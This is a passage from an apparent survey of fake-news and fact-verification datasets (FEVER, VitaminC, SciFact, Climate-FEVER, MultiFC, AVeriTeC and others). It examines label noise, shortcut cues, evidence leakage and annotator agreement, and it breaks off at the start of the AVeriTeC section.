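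A 2023 comparison by Lin and colleagues, cited by Thibault and colleagues, also found that experts generally rate news sites similarly. This agreement makes publisher labels a sound basis for studying sites, but the labels can still be wrong for individual articles.

Researchers who draw up their own lists of sites agree less. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (Khan, Khondaker and colleagues, 2021) lists the right-wing site Breitbart as a trusted source, along with Reuters and the New York Times. TDS2020, one of the datasets in Murayama's survey, lists Breitbart as a source of fake news. A model that learned Breitbart's style from one of these datasets would mislabel the site's articles in the other.

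### When an accurate article has a bad label

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an article mislabelled because of its publisher. In September 2018 the Daily Mail accurately reported that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The BBC published a very similar article the same day. But NELA-GT labels the Daily Mail article "unreliable" because Media Bias/Fact Check gives the newspaper a low rating for factual reporting.

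Suppose a dataset has 1,000 articles from each of ten websites, five rated good and five rated bad. Serious falsehoods appear in 2% of the articles from the good sites and 30% of those from the bad sites.

| Sites | Articles | With a serious falsehood | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reliable | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 |
| Five unreliable | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |

The publisher labels are wrong for 3,600 of the 10,000 articles, nearly all of them accurate articles on unreliable sites. A perfect fact-checker would flag the 1,600 articles with falsehoods and match the labels only 64% of the time. If each site ended its articles with its own newsletter advertisement, a program that recognised the ten advertisements would match the labels 100% of the time without using the news text. That program would do no better than chance on an eleventh site, where the fact-checker would do as well as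 before.

All of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters, whose reports usually open with a place name followed by "(Reuters)". A program that searches for that word can label most of the dataset correctly.

### Keeping training and test sites apart

Zhou and colleagues tested how much models rely on recognising sites. They used articles from NELA-GT-2018, with equal numbers from reliable and unreliable sites, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the usual random split, articles from the same site appear in both the training and test data. They compared this with a split by site, in which every test article came from a site absent from the training data.

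In a third experiment, they went back to the random split but shuffled the labels among the sites. The BBC might now count as unreliable and a conspiracy site as reliable. Since the labels no longer had anything to do with reliability, a model could do well only by learning which label belonged to which site. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Random split | Sites kept apart | Random split, shuffled labels |
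|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, headline only | 77.5 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| RoBERTa, headline only | 85.2 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa, headline and article | 96.9 | 80.4 | 95.0 |

RoBERTa was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with real ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models memorise the sites instead of doing the real task. The result with shuffled labels shows only that RoBERTa can memorise sites, but the fall from 96.9% to 80.4% on new sites suggests that it also did so with the real labels.

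An accuracy of 80.4% is well above chance, so some of what the model learned carries over to new sites, but not dependably. Zhou and colleagues divided the sites at random five times, and accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%. The model did best on sites whose articles resembled those of training sites with the same label. The articles it labelled correctly were often about sport, and those it got wrong were mostly about politics.

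Time mattered less. Models trained on articles from 2018 showed no clear decline in performance over 2019, so they probably weren't relying on particular events. Zhou and colleagues caution that a longer gap, or an event as large as the Covid-19 pandemic, might change this.

They also combined the predictions for all of a site's articles into one verdict on the site, which is what publisher labels describe. RoBERTa classified 85% of unseen sites correctly, or 88% when it read only headlines, compared with 69% for always giving the most common label. It did worse on sites with fewer than 100 articles. This is a serious limitation because established sites can be put on a blocklist, so the sites that need a prediction are mostly new.

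Zhou and colleagues expect new unreliable sites to behave differently from old ones, which would push accuracy towards the lower end of the range. Sites written by language models may be an example, since their operators can easily imitate a mainstream newspaper's style. NELA-GT-2022 ends a month after the release of ChatGPT, so it contains little or nothing from the period when such sites became easy to produce.

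### Datasets that judge each article

For BuzzFeedNews, five journalists checked what nine news outlets had posted on Facebook during seven days shortly before the 2016 American election. They examined each post and the article it linked to, claim by claim. Surveys give the dataset's size as either 2,282 or 1,627. According to *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), the smaller number is how many articles Martin Potthast and colleagues could still obtain for a study of writing style. Of those, 299 were fake.

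Potthast's team used a program to predict, from style alone, whether an article came from a hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) or a mainstream outlet, and its accuracy was 0.75. On the same articles, its accuracy in telling fake from real was 0.55, which was too low to be useful.

*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) contains articles that PolitiFact and Gossip Cop had checked and the tweets that spread them. The political part has 432 fake articles and 624 real ones. The fake ones come from 301 publishers, so memorising sites would be of limited use to a classifier.

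Gossip Cop supplied too few real articles for the celebrity part because it mostly debunks rumours, and about 90% of its stories had scores below 5 out of 10. Shu and colleagues therefore took articles from the entertainment site E! Online and counted all of them as real. By their description, 16,817 of FakeNewsNet's 23,196 articles, nearly three quarters, have labels based on the publisher's reputation.

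The fake celebrity articles were also hard to find, because Gossip Cop didn't link to the stories it debunked. Shu and colleagues used a program to turn Gossip Cop's headlines back into the original rumours and search Google for them. For example, it removed the "NOT" from a headline about Jennifer Aniston not wearing Brad Pitt's engagement ring. Such searches sometimes find the wrong article. Zhou and colleagues found one labelled "unreliable" that only reports celebrities' reactions to a terrorist attack in New York, pairing each with a tweet.

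Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple word-counting model on FakeNewsNet's headlines, which was about 78% accurate. The words that most strongly predicted a fake article were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer", while those that predicted a real one included "season" and "awards". BERT, which read both the headlines and the articles, reached only 81%. About 75% of FakeNewsNet's articles are real, so unless the researchers balanced the labels, always answering "real" would have done nearly as well.

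FA-KES covers the Syrian war, and its labels come from comparing articles with outside evidence. Abu Salem, Al Feel and colleagues (2019), in *FA-KES*, collected English-language articles from 15 outlets, including Reuters, Syrian state media and an outlet linked to the opposition. They labelled the articles in three steps:

1. Three paid online workers read each article and recorded the date and place of an attack, the numbers of civilians, children, women and fighters killed, the cause of death, and whom the article blamed.
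2. A program matched these details to the closest event in the database of the Violations Documentation Center, an organisation that records deaths in the war.
3. Another program sorted the articles into two groups by how closely they matched. The closer group, with 426 articles, became "true" and the other 378 became "fake".

"Fake" here means that the casualty details differ from one organisation's records. The label doesn't imply intent to deceive, and an honest early report could be labelled fake because the death toll later rose. The second program, not a person, decided how large a difference counted as fake.

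FA-KES also allows a comparison of the two kinds of label. A media researcher on the team judged 50 of the articles by the outlet's reputation and how well each article attributed its information. These judgments agreed with the database labels at a kappa of only 0.43. Abu Salem and colleagues conclude that reputation and fact-checking can lead to different verdicts, especially when an otherwise credible report gets a few facts wrong.

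### FakeNewsAMT and Celebrity

Separating the sites doesn't remove every shortcut, because the way researchers obtain fake articles also leaves traces. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues built two datasets by different methods. For FakeNewsAMT, they took 240 real news excerpts, 40 on each of six topics, and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to write a false version of each in a journalistic style. In one pair, the Nintendo Switch games console costs $299 in the real version and $99 in the fake one.

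The Celebrity dataset pairs fake articles from the web with real ones about the same people. The articles were checked using Gossip Cop and other sources. The 2017 version had 200 articles, and the published version has 500.

They trained a simple classifier on several kinds of language features. Word categories count, for example, emotional words and pronouns, while readability features measure things like word length and sentence complexity. These are the accuracies for the 2017 version, where guessing would score 0.50:

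| Trained on | Tested on | Word categories | Readability | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsAMT | FakeNewsAMT | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Celebrity | Celebrity | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Celebrity | FakeNewsAMT | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| FakeNewsAMT | Celebrity | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With all features, the classifier trained on FakeNewsAMT labelled almost every celebrity article as real. Neural networks also transferred poorly between the two datasets. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2020) reported 54.3% accuracy when training on FakeNewsAMT and testing on Celebrity, and 68.5% in the other direction.

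A change of topic can't explain much of this drop. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues also trained on five of FakeNewsAMT's topics and tested on the sixth. With all features, accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85, no worse than when every topic was in the training data. With readability features alone, accuracy varied more, at 0.91 for politics but 0.51 for sport.

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues suggest that different kinds of deception have different linguistic properties, but who wrote the texts may matter just as much. In FakeNewsAMT, journalists wrote the real texts and paid workers wrote the fake ones, so a classifier could succeed by telling the two groups of writers apart. In Celebrity, both real and fake articles came from magazines and websites, and readability features were useless. A classifier could use length there instead, since the real articles averaged 709 words and the fake ones 399.

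Two people who judged the same articles by reading them were right 70–71% of the time on FakeNewsAMT and 77–80% on Celebrity. They weren't checking facts either. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether a console costs $299 or $99, and can only judge which price seems more plausible.

### From articles to statements

Rashkin, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Truth of Varying Shades*, tested style on both articles and single statements. Their articles came from mainstream news agencies and newspapers and from seven unreliable sites, which they sorted into three types with the help of a list in US News & World Report:

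- **Satire**, such as The Onion, which imitates news but expects readers to get the joke.
- **Hoaxes**, such as American News, which try to make readers believe a paranoid story.
- **Propaganda**, such as Natural News, which promotes a political or social agenda and often mixes truth with falsehood.

They counted certain kinds of words in each article and compared the unreliable sites with the trusted sources:

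| Kind of word | Frequency on unreliable sites relative to trusted ones |
|---|---|
| Swear words | 7.00 |
| "You" and related words | 6.73 |
| "I" and related words | 2.06 |
| Superlatives | 1.17 |
| Words about money | 0.57 |
| Words about hearing, as in reported speech | 0.50 |
| Numbers | 0.43 |

The unreliable articles were about a third longer on average. If the counts were not adjusted for length, the extra length alone may explain a ratio as small as the one for superlatives, but the large differences would remain.

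A classifier that sorted articles into the four types had an F1 of 0.91 on sites from its training data and 0.65 on other sites, compared with 0.26 for guessing. Some of its strongest clues had little to do with truth, such as "Washington" and "on monday" for trusted news and "vaccines" and "syria" for propaganda.

Rashkin and colleagues then applied similar methods to 4,366 direct quotations rated by PolitiFact. They kept each speaker's quotations in the same data split so that a model couldn't learn who tends to lie. The best macro F1 was 0.56 for predicting true or false and 0.22 for predicting the six ratings, compared with 0.39 and 0.06 for always giving the most common answer. They conclude that stylistic cues can help determine truthfulness, but 0.56 is only slightly better than the roughly 0.50 expected from guessing.

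Khan and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models. RoBERTa was 98% accurate on a set of 6,335 political articles and 96% accurate on a mixture of about 80,000 articles, but only 62% accurate on LIAR's statements. The mixture includes the same seven unreliable sites that Rashkin and colleagues used, and the researchers didn't keep training and test sites separate. On the political articles, RoBERTa passed 90% after training on 500 examples, which Khan and colleagues attribute to its language pretraining. But a model can't learn enough about American politics from 500 articles to verify new ones, so it must have relied on an easier signal.

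Part of the gap is due to length, since an article of several hundred words gives a model far more evidence of style than a statement of 18 words. The tasks also differ. Article datasets rarely mark a specific statement that could be checked against evidence, so they test whether a model recognises sources and styles more than whether it can verify claims. Even BuzzFeed's journalists, who checked articles claim by claim, recorded one verdict for each whole article. Thibault and colleagues left articles out of their quality tests because opinion and background can obscure the main claim.

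NELA-GT-2022 is even less suited to verification. To avoid copyright problems, Gruppi and colleagues replaced 7 of every 100 words in longer articles, and about a quarter of the words in shorter ones, with "@". A model can still recognise a site's style from the remaining words, but a replaced word may be a "not" or a number that determines whether a sentence is true.

FA-KES comes closest to containing checkable claims. Workers extracted the date, place and number of deaths from each article, and a program can compare these details with a record of the same attack.

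## Claims built from Wikipedia and scientific papers

FA-KES checks news reports against one fixed record of deaths. Similarly, in datasets built from Wikipedia and scientific papers, a system judges each claim using a collection of texts that the dataset's creators chose in advance. Nobody can list every document that bears on a senator's remark, so a wrong verdict could come from a bad search or from bad reasoning. With a fixed collection and gold evidence, researchers can score separately whether a system found the right page, picked the right sentences and drew the right conclusion.

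The labels record only how a claim relates to these texts, so a supported claim can still be false.

### How annotators made FEVER

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the largest of the early datasets, is built from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Each annotator received a random sentence and wrote claims containing one fact each. The annotator also saw the first sentence of every page that sentence linked to, which made harder claims possible. For example, one annotator used a list of India's neighbours and the entry for China to write that India borders the world's most populous country.

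The annotators then altered the claims in up to six ways. The guidelines illustrate these with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Alteration | Altered claim |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France |
| Substitute something different | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner |
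| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU |

Altering a claim in FEVER doesn't determine whether the new version is true. For example, knowing that Obama toured the UK doesn't tell us whether he also visited France. In a second stage, annotators who knew the Wikipedia page but not the original sentence marked the sentences that supported or refuted each claim. They labelled 93,367 claims supported, 43,107 refuted and 48,971 "not enough info" (NEI). About 17% of the claims need evidence from more than one sentence.

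FEVER's 50 annotators were native speakers of American English who were trained for the task. They didn't need subject expertise because they were instructed to judge from the text and ignore what they already knew. They could label a claim "refuted" only if the text ruled it out, so some plainly false claims are labelled NEI. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but Thorne and colleagues wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled NEI because a person can have two nationalities. Similarly, annotators could refute a claim that an actor appeared in a film only if the dates made it impossible.

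Thorne and colleagues checked 227 claims themselves and found only four wrong labels. Missing evidence was more common. The ordinary annotators found 72% of the relevant sentences that expert annotators found by searching all of Wikipedia without a time limit.

### FEVER scores then and now

The first system for FEVER searched for the five pages closest in wording to the claim, picked five sentences from them, and passed these to a neural network that chose the label. Thorne and colleagues could measure each step on its own:

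| Step | Result on the development data |
|---|---|
| The five pages contain all the evidence needed | 55% of supported and refuted claims |
| The five sentences contain all of it | 44% of supported and refuted claims |
| The network chooses the right label when given the marked sentences | 81% of all claims |

The search was the weaker part. On the test set, the whole system chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, compared with about 33% for guessing. It scored 31.87% when "supported" and "refuted" answers also needed the right evidence to count. The lower figure somewhat understates the system's accuracy, because in 22% of a sample of 961 errors, the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed.

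Scores have since risen a great deal. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) gives 79% as the best label accuracy for a complete system on the development data by 2020. When researchers supply the evidence, accuracy reaches 96.8%, according to *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021). That leaves little room for improvement: if about 2% of the labels are wrong, as the check of 227 claims suggests, a system that judged every claim correctly would score only about 98%. Research has largely moved to harder material, such as FEVEROUS, which adds evidence from tables, and Usmanova and colleagues left FEVER out of their 2026 comparison.

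### Words that give away the label

A high score on FEVER doesn't prove that a model has compared the claim with the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone, and it labeled 61.7% of claims correctly, only about eight percentage points below a leading system that used evidence.

To find out why, they looked for pairs of words that were both common and closely tied to one label. They ranked each pair *w* for a label *l* by local mutual information:

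LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) × log(p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*))

The logarithm is large when the words make the label much more likely than usual, and the first factor keeps very rare phrases from dominating the list. These were among the top pairs for "refuted":

| Words in the claim | Share refuted, training data | Share refuted, development data |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
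| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |

Only about a fifth of the training claims are refuted, so phrases such as "failed to" and "yet to" are strong clues that a claim is refuted. They come from the way annotators altered true claims. Thorne and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, so their software highlighted any alteration containing "not" to discourage lazy negations. Annotators may have switched to these other phrases, which reveal the label just as well.

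BERT could also have learned some of the facts from Wikipedia, which was part of its training data. Schuster and colleagues tested this with a simpler claim-only model. Its accuracy was 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, so prior knowledge explained little of its accuracy.

They then built a test in which the claim's wording is useless. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that reverse the facts:

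| Claim | Evidence: Roth is an English actor | Evidence: Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Tim Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

In the new pairs, every claim appears once with each label, so a model that uses only the claim can't beat 50%. Three models that had scored 81–86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored only 56–59% on these pairs. Giving less weight to training claims with phrases that hint at the label raised BERT's score from 58.3% to 61.6% but lowered its FEVER score by 1.6 points.

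Part of the drop may instead come from a model's prior knowledge. The American Tim Roth is invented, so a model that has learned about the real one could get those pairs wrong without relying on phrases like "did not". Schuster and colleagues would count that as a failure too, because they want a model to base its verdict on the evidence it receives.

Evidence does help models on FEVER, though. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports 61.5% for RoBERTa with only the claim and 88.9% with claim and evidence. On MultiFC and LIAR-PLUS, which use naturally occurring claims, the same model did better without the accompanying text. The wording of FEVER's claims gives away more about their labels, but its evidence does settle whether the claims are true.

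### VitaminC's paired evidence

The test with reversed facts has only 956 pairs, too few for training. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay built VitaminC from a much larger source of contrasting evidence, the edits people make to Wikipedia. One edit, for example, changed the figure for worldwide sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. An annotator wrote one claim that sales were below 5 million and another that they were above 5 million. The old sentence supports the first claim and refutes the second, and the new sentence does the opposite.

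Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. Seventy native English speakers then wrote the claims, producing 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Annotators created another 163,180 pairs by inventing edits to the evidence for FEVER claims.

A claim-only model trained on the real edits was right 50% of the time, no better than always answering "supported". The pairs also showed that FEVER-trained models made little use of evidence. When a change in the evidence should have changed the label, one such model changed its answer in only 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%, with almost no loss of accuracy on FEVER.

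VitaminC tests careful reading of a single sentence and doesn't involve any search. Its claims are also artificial. About half of those from real edits concern quantities, which makes the dataset useful for testing whether systems detect changed numbers. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) uses it this way after discarding the invented edits. The paper has 5,227 cases where one claim gets opposite labels only because a figure in the evidence changed.

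### SciFact

Scientific claims need annotators who understand them. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) uses claims written from sentences in which one biomedical paper cites another. In one such sentence, the writers propose a study "given the major role that IL-6 signaling plays" in a disease of the arteries. The annotator, who had not seen the cited paper's abstract, turned this into the claim "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease".

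The claim writers were four specialists in language technology for scientific text, fifteen life-science undergraduates, and four graduate students in medicine or the life sciences. People with similar backgrounds then compared each claim with the cited abstracts and marked the sentences that justified each decision. Nobody judged their own claims.

A paper usually supports what other papers cite it for, so writing claims from citations yields few refuted ones. One of the language specialists therefore reversed existing claims, avoiding obvious words such as "not". For example, a claim that a high microerythrocyte count "protects against" severe anaemia became a claim that it "raises vulnerability" to the condition. This seems to have worked, since a model given only the claims was right 44.5% of the time, barely better than the 41% from always answering "supports". COVID-Fact, a dataset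 of claims from a Reddit forum, automated the reversal by having a language model replace words. *Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vladika and Matthes, 2023) reports that some of the resulting claims were unusable.

Wadden and colleagues call their 1,409 claims natural because the claims were based on real citation sentences. That description doesn't fit the reversed claims among them, which no scientist had made.

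The collection was kept to 5,183 abstracts because in a larger one, a system could find a relevant abstract that no annotator had read, and the scoring would count it as a mistake. The first system had an F1 of 0.47 when it had to find the abstracts and supply the right supporting sentences, and 0.73 when it was given the abstracts. The best system that Usmanova and colleagues tested in 2026 had a macro F1 of 0.70 for the label alone.

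Each SciFact label applies to one claim and one abstract. Wadden and colleagues explain that an overall verdict on a claim would take a systematic review by a team of experts. When they tried their system on new claims about Covid-19, it found abstracts that disagreed on whether patients had responded well to the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir. One reported a fall in the amount of virus, and another reported that the treatment had failed. SciFact contains no claims with such conflicting evidence.

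### Climate-FEVER and ClimateCheck

Diggelmann and colleagues applied FEVER's method to natural claims. They collected more than 3,000 from the internet, half from scientifically informed sources and half from climate sceptics. Climate scientists then voted on which ones were clear, complete sentences for which evidence might exist, which left 1,535. These are much more complicated than FEVER's claims, which include "The Gray wolf is threatened by global warming." One internet claim is that the UN's climate panel is misleading humanity about both climate change and sea levels, and that a cooling period driven by the sun is near.

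A program selected five Wikipedia sentences for each claim, which gave 7,675 claim-sentence pairs. Usually two or three annotators judged each pair, from a group that included climate scientists and machine-learning specialists. Their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the ten batches of pairs, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.52.

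One claim in Climate-FEVER was that "97% consensus on human-caused global warming has been disproven". The 97% figure describes climate scientists, but the evidence included a poll of the American public, and the annotators disagreed about whether it refuted the claim. Another claim said that sea level would rise six metres if the Greenland ice sheet melted, while Wikipedia gave about seven. Climate-FEVER counts this as support because the general point holds, whereas in VitaminC a smaller difference between two figures can reverse a label.

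Diggelmann and colleagues also combined the five judgments into a label for the whole claim. A claim is supported if at least one sentence supports it and none refutes it, and refuted if at least one sentence refutes it and none supports it. If some sentences support the claim and others refute it, it is "disputed", a label that FEVER lacks. The totals are 655 supported, 253 refuted, 153 disputed and 474 NEI.

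Under this rule, one sentence can decide the label. The claim that polar ice "modestly receded for several years" from 2005 counts as refuted because of a Wikipedia reference titled "Continued Sea Ice Decline in 2005", which seems to support the claim. The other four evidence sentences were NEI and did not affect the label. Diggelmann and colleagues consider a final verdict impossible in principle and assigned these labels only to measure how a FEVER-style system performs.

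ClimateCheck uses research abstracts instead of Wikipedia. According to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025), the organisers took claims from existing collections, kept those worth checking scientifically, and rephrased them as single statements in the style of tweets. The announcement of the SDP 2025 Workshop's *ClimateCheck* (2025) competition states that a program generated some of the claims. The common description of them as social media posts is therefore only partly right.

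*The ClimateCheck Dataset* (Abu Ahmad et al., 2025) describes the first version, which had 435 claims and 3,048 claim-abstract pairs, with one to seventeen abstracts per claim. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev et al., 2026) expanded it to 958 claims and 4,927 pairs, using the same five annotators. Of these pairs, 2,148 are labelled "supports", 717 "refutes" and 2,062 "not enough information".

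The best 2026 entry had an F1 of 0.74 for labelling pairs, slightly above the previous year's winner. Its top five search results contained, on average, 44% of the abstracts that annotators had marked as evidence. Even a perfect search couldn't reach 100%, because the test claims have about six such abstracts each. Annotators can't judge every abstract that a system might find, so the label score ignores unannotated pairs.

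Usmanova and colleagues suspect that the wording of claims in ClimateCheck is strongly linked to their labels. They found that a model trained on the claims alone was 62% accurate, better than language models that also received search results.

### PubHealth

PubHealth is the only one of these datasets whose labels come from journalists. Its 11,832 claims come from fact-checking websites and news about health. Many are headlines, so whoever wrote the sentence may not be the person who first made the claim. Vladika and Matthes note that some are generic titles with nothing to check.

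PubHealth's evidence is the journalists' own text about each claim, so a system doesn't have to search a separate collection. The dataset also has a "mixed" label for claims that combine true and false statements. Pan and colleagues use a version with only the three standard labels, in which 60% of the claims are supported, 36% refuted and 4% NEI. The supported share is unusually high for material from fact-checkers, possibly because the dataset also includes news headlines.

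### What "refuted" means

The same word describes quite different findings in these datasets:

| Dataset | Agreement between annotators | What "refuted" means |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.68 | One or more Wikipedia sentences contradict the claim |
| VitaminC | 0.71 | One version of a Wikipedia sentence contradicts it |
| SciFact | 0.75 | One study's abstract contradicts it |
| ClimateCheck | 0.73 | One study's abstract contradicts it |
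| Climate-FEVER | 0.33 | At least one of five Wikipedia sentences contradicts it and none supports it |
| PubHealth | Labels come from published verdicts | Journalists who weighed the evidence judged it false |

The first four figures are kappas and the fifth is an alpha, so small differences between them mean little. The annotators' tasks also differed, since FEVER's annotators had to find the evidence and SciFact's received it. But Climate-FEVER's figure is clearly low. Abu Ahmad and colleagues cite 0.667 as the usual minimum for alpha in this kind of research. SciFact's figure shows that trained people can agree on what an abstract implies for a simple claim, but not that they would agree on whether the claim is true.

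The meaning of the NEI (not enough information) label also varies. In FEVER it means that Wikipedia doesn't settle the claim, and in SciFact that the provided abstracts don't. Vladika and Matthes point out that in some other scientific datasets, the label requires evidence indicating that the question is still open.

A Climate-FEVER example shows the difference between a supported claim and a true one most clearly. The claim is that a paper by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels attributes half of the global warming trend from 1980 to 2002 to urban heat islands, the extra warmth of built-up areas. Wikipedia reports that the two reached roughly this conclusion, so the claim is supported, and it is also true.

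Without the mention of the paper, the claim becomes "Urban heat islands caused half of the global warming trend from 1980 to 2002". Under the rules of SciFact or ClimateCheck, an annotator given an abstract that stated this conclusion would have to choose "supports". Yet the claim is false. Another Wikipedia passage in Climate-FEVER attributes the warming of the past 50 years primarily to human emissions of heat-trapping gases. The annotator's label would still be correct under those rules, as would the same answer from a model, but an application would be wrong to show its users "true" because one paper supported the claim.

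## Where the evidence comes from and when it gives away the verdict

Under SciFact's rules, a false claim about urban heat islands counts as supported if the annotator's abstract agrees with it. The evidence a system may read matters just as much for natural claims from fact-checkers' archives. Two datasets with the same claim and verdict can still set different tasks if their creators allow different evidence.

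One false claim that PolitiFact checked was "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". It relied on the false premise that the vaccines use squalene, a substance extracted from sharks. Here is what a system would have to do with this claim under five different rules:

| What the system may read | Datasets with this rule | What the shark claim requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | LIAR | Guessing from the wording, or remembering the answer from training |
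| The fact-checker's own article | LIAR-PLUS, PolitiHop | Understanding an explanation of why the claim is false |
| Search results from any date | MultiFC, X-Fact | Recognising a published fact-check, if the search finds one |
| A fixed collection | FEVER, SciFact, Climate-FEVER | Finding passages on vaccines and squalene, if the collection has any |
| The web up to the date of the claim | AVeriTeC | Working out that the claim depends on squalene, then finding out whether the vaccines contain it |

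The last rule comes closest to a fact-checker's position, although a journalist can also interview people.

### Search results that contain the verdict

Augenstein and colleagues stored ten Google results with each claim in MultiFC. Wikipedia was the most frequent source, with 4.4% of the results, and Snopes was second with 4.0%. PolitiFact (1.2%), FactCheck.org (1.1%), Gossip Cop (1.1%) and Hoax-Slayer (0.7%) were also among the 30 most frequent sites. Together, these five fact-checkers account for about eight pages for every ten claims, and they also supplied many of the claims.

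Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, measured how often the results gave away the answer. For 16,244 MultiFC claims that fact-checkers had judged to be misinformation, they searched the results for fact-checkers' web addresses and for telltale phrases, which can appear when other sites repeat published verdicts. For example, a Pinterest page that mentioned "fake news reports" was among the results for a claim that the country singer Merle Haggard left his entire estate to an LGBT group.

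The program flagged 69.7% of the claims as having leaked evidence. The researchers then checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims by hand and found leaks for 97 of the flagged claims and 32 of the unflagged ones. If both samples are typical, about 77% of all the claims had leaked evidence.

They then trained BERT on claims and search results together, and compared its scores on test claims with and without a detected leak:

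| Source of claims | Detected leak | Test claims | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Yes | 2,111 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
| PolitiFact | No | 606 | 0.259 | 0.256 |
| Snopes | Yes | 482 | 0.687 | 0.306 |
| Snopes | No | 532 | 0.572 | 0.330 |

On PolitiFact claims, BERT lost more than half its score when there was no leak. On Snopes claims, its accuracy fell but its macro F1 rose slightly. Most Snopes claims are false, and BERT seems to have treated signs of a leak as a reason to answer "false" and so missed claims with rarer labels. Claims with leaks might also be easier, so Glockner and colleagues tested the same claims with leaked and with unleaked evidence, and again found that leaks made a difference.

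This helps explain why Hansen and colleagues found that BERT judged PolitiFact claims better from search snippets alone than from the claim and snippets together. Many of the snippets contained the verdict. The titles of the search results alone gave a macro F1 of 0.551 on PolitiFact claims with a leak, compared with 0.211 on those without.

### Counter-evidence that only a fact-check supplies

Deleting the leaked pages does not leave a clean dataset, because the remaining pages may contain little that refutes the claim. Of the 100 claims the program had not flagged, only 15 had refuting evidence that didn't derive from a fact-check.

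Glockner and colleagues argue that counter-evidence to misinformation normally does not exist until someone fact-checks the claim. FEVER includes the false claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network, which any page describing it as Spanish-language refutes. But nobody had reason to write that vaccine production would not kill half a million sharks until somebody claimed that it would, and the fact-check then became the counter-evidence.

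To find out how journalists refute such claims, the researchers read PolitiFact and Snopes articles on 100 false or mostly false claims. They set aside 25 that needed image analysis or involved things like scam websites, and sorted the rest by the main method:

| How the fact-checker refuted the claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning or source behind it did not support it | 35 | The Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts (the tax legislation behind the claim did not support this) |
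| Found evidence that contradicts the claim directly | 20 | Ron DeSantis was never asked about coronavirus (an interview transcript shows that he was) |
| Traced it to a source that is not credible | 14 | A terrorist in Barcelona was Barack Obama's cousin (from a satirical article) |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 | |
| Relied entirely on experts | 1 | |

For 49 of the 75 claims, the journalists needed to know where the claim came from. The text of the tax legislation, for example, is useful evidence only once a checker knows that the "spying" claim was based on it. A system that searches using only the claim's wording can properly refute only the 20 claims that other evidence contradicts directly.

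The sample is small and covers two American websites, so the exact shares are uncertain. The argument is also weaker for current language models, which may well link a claim about sharks and vaccines to squalene. But a system would still have to confirm why somebody made the claim.

The researchers also audited 16 datasets. Six contained no natural misinformation, because annotators or programs had produced the false claims in a way that guaranteed counter-evidence. For the other ten, they asked whether the evidence was sufficient to justify the verdict and whether it was free of information that existed only after the fact-check:

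| Evidence | Datasets | Sufficient | Free of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact-checker's article | LIAR-PLUS, PolitiHop | Yes | No |
| Documents the fact-checker used | Hanselowski's Snopes corpus, PubHealth, WatClaimCheck | No | Yes |
| Wikipedia, research papers and similar sources | Climate-FEVER, HealthVer | No | Yes |
| Search results | MultiFC, X-Fact, an Arabic dataset by Baly and colleagues | No | No |

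None of the ten met both conditions. A fact-checker's own documents are insufficient because a document on squalene, for example, means little without the article's explanation of why it matters. PubHealth passes the test for leaks only if a system reads these documents and not the journalists' own text.

### How AVeriTeC limits leaks

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, tried to meet both conditions with natural claims. They started with 8,000 fact-checking articles and ended with 4,568 claims from 50 organisations, all in English. Different annotators worked on each step:

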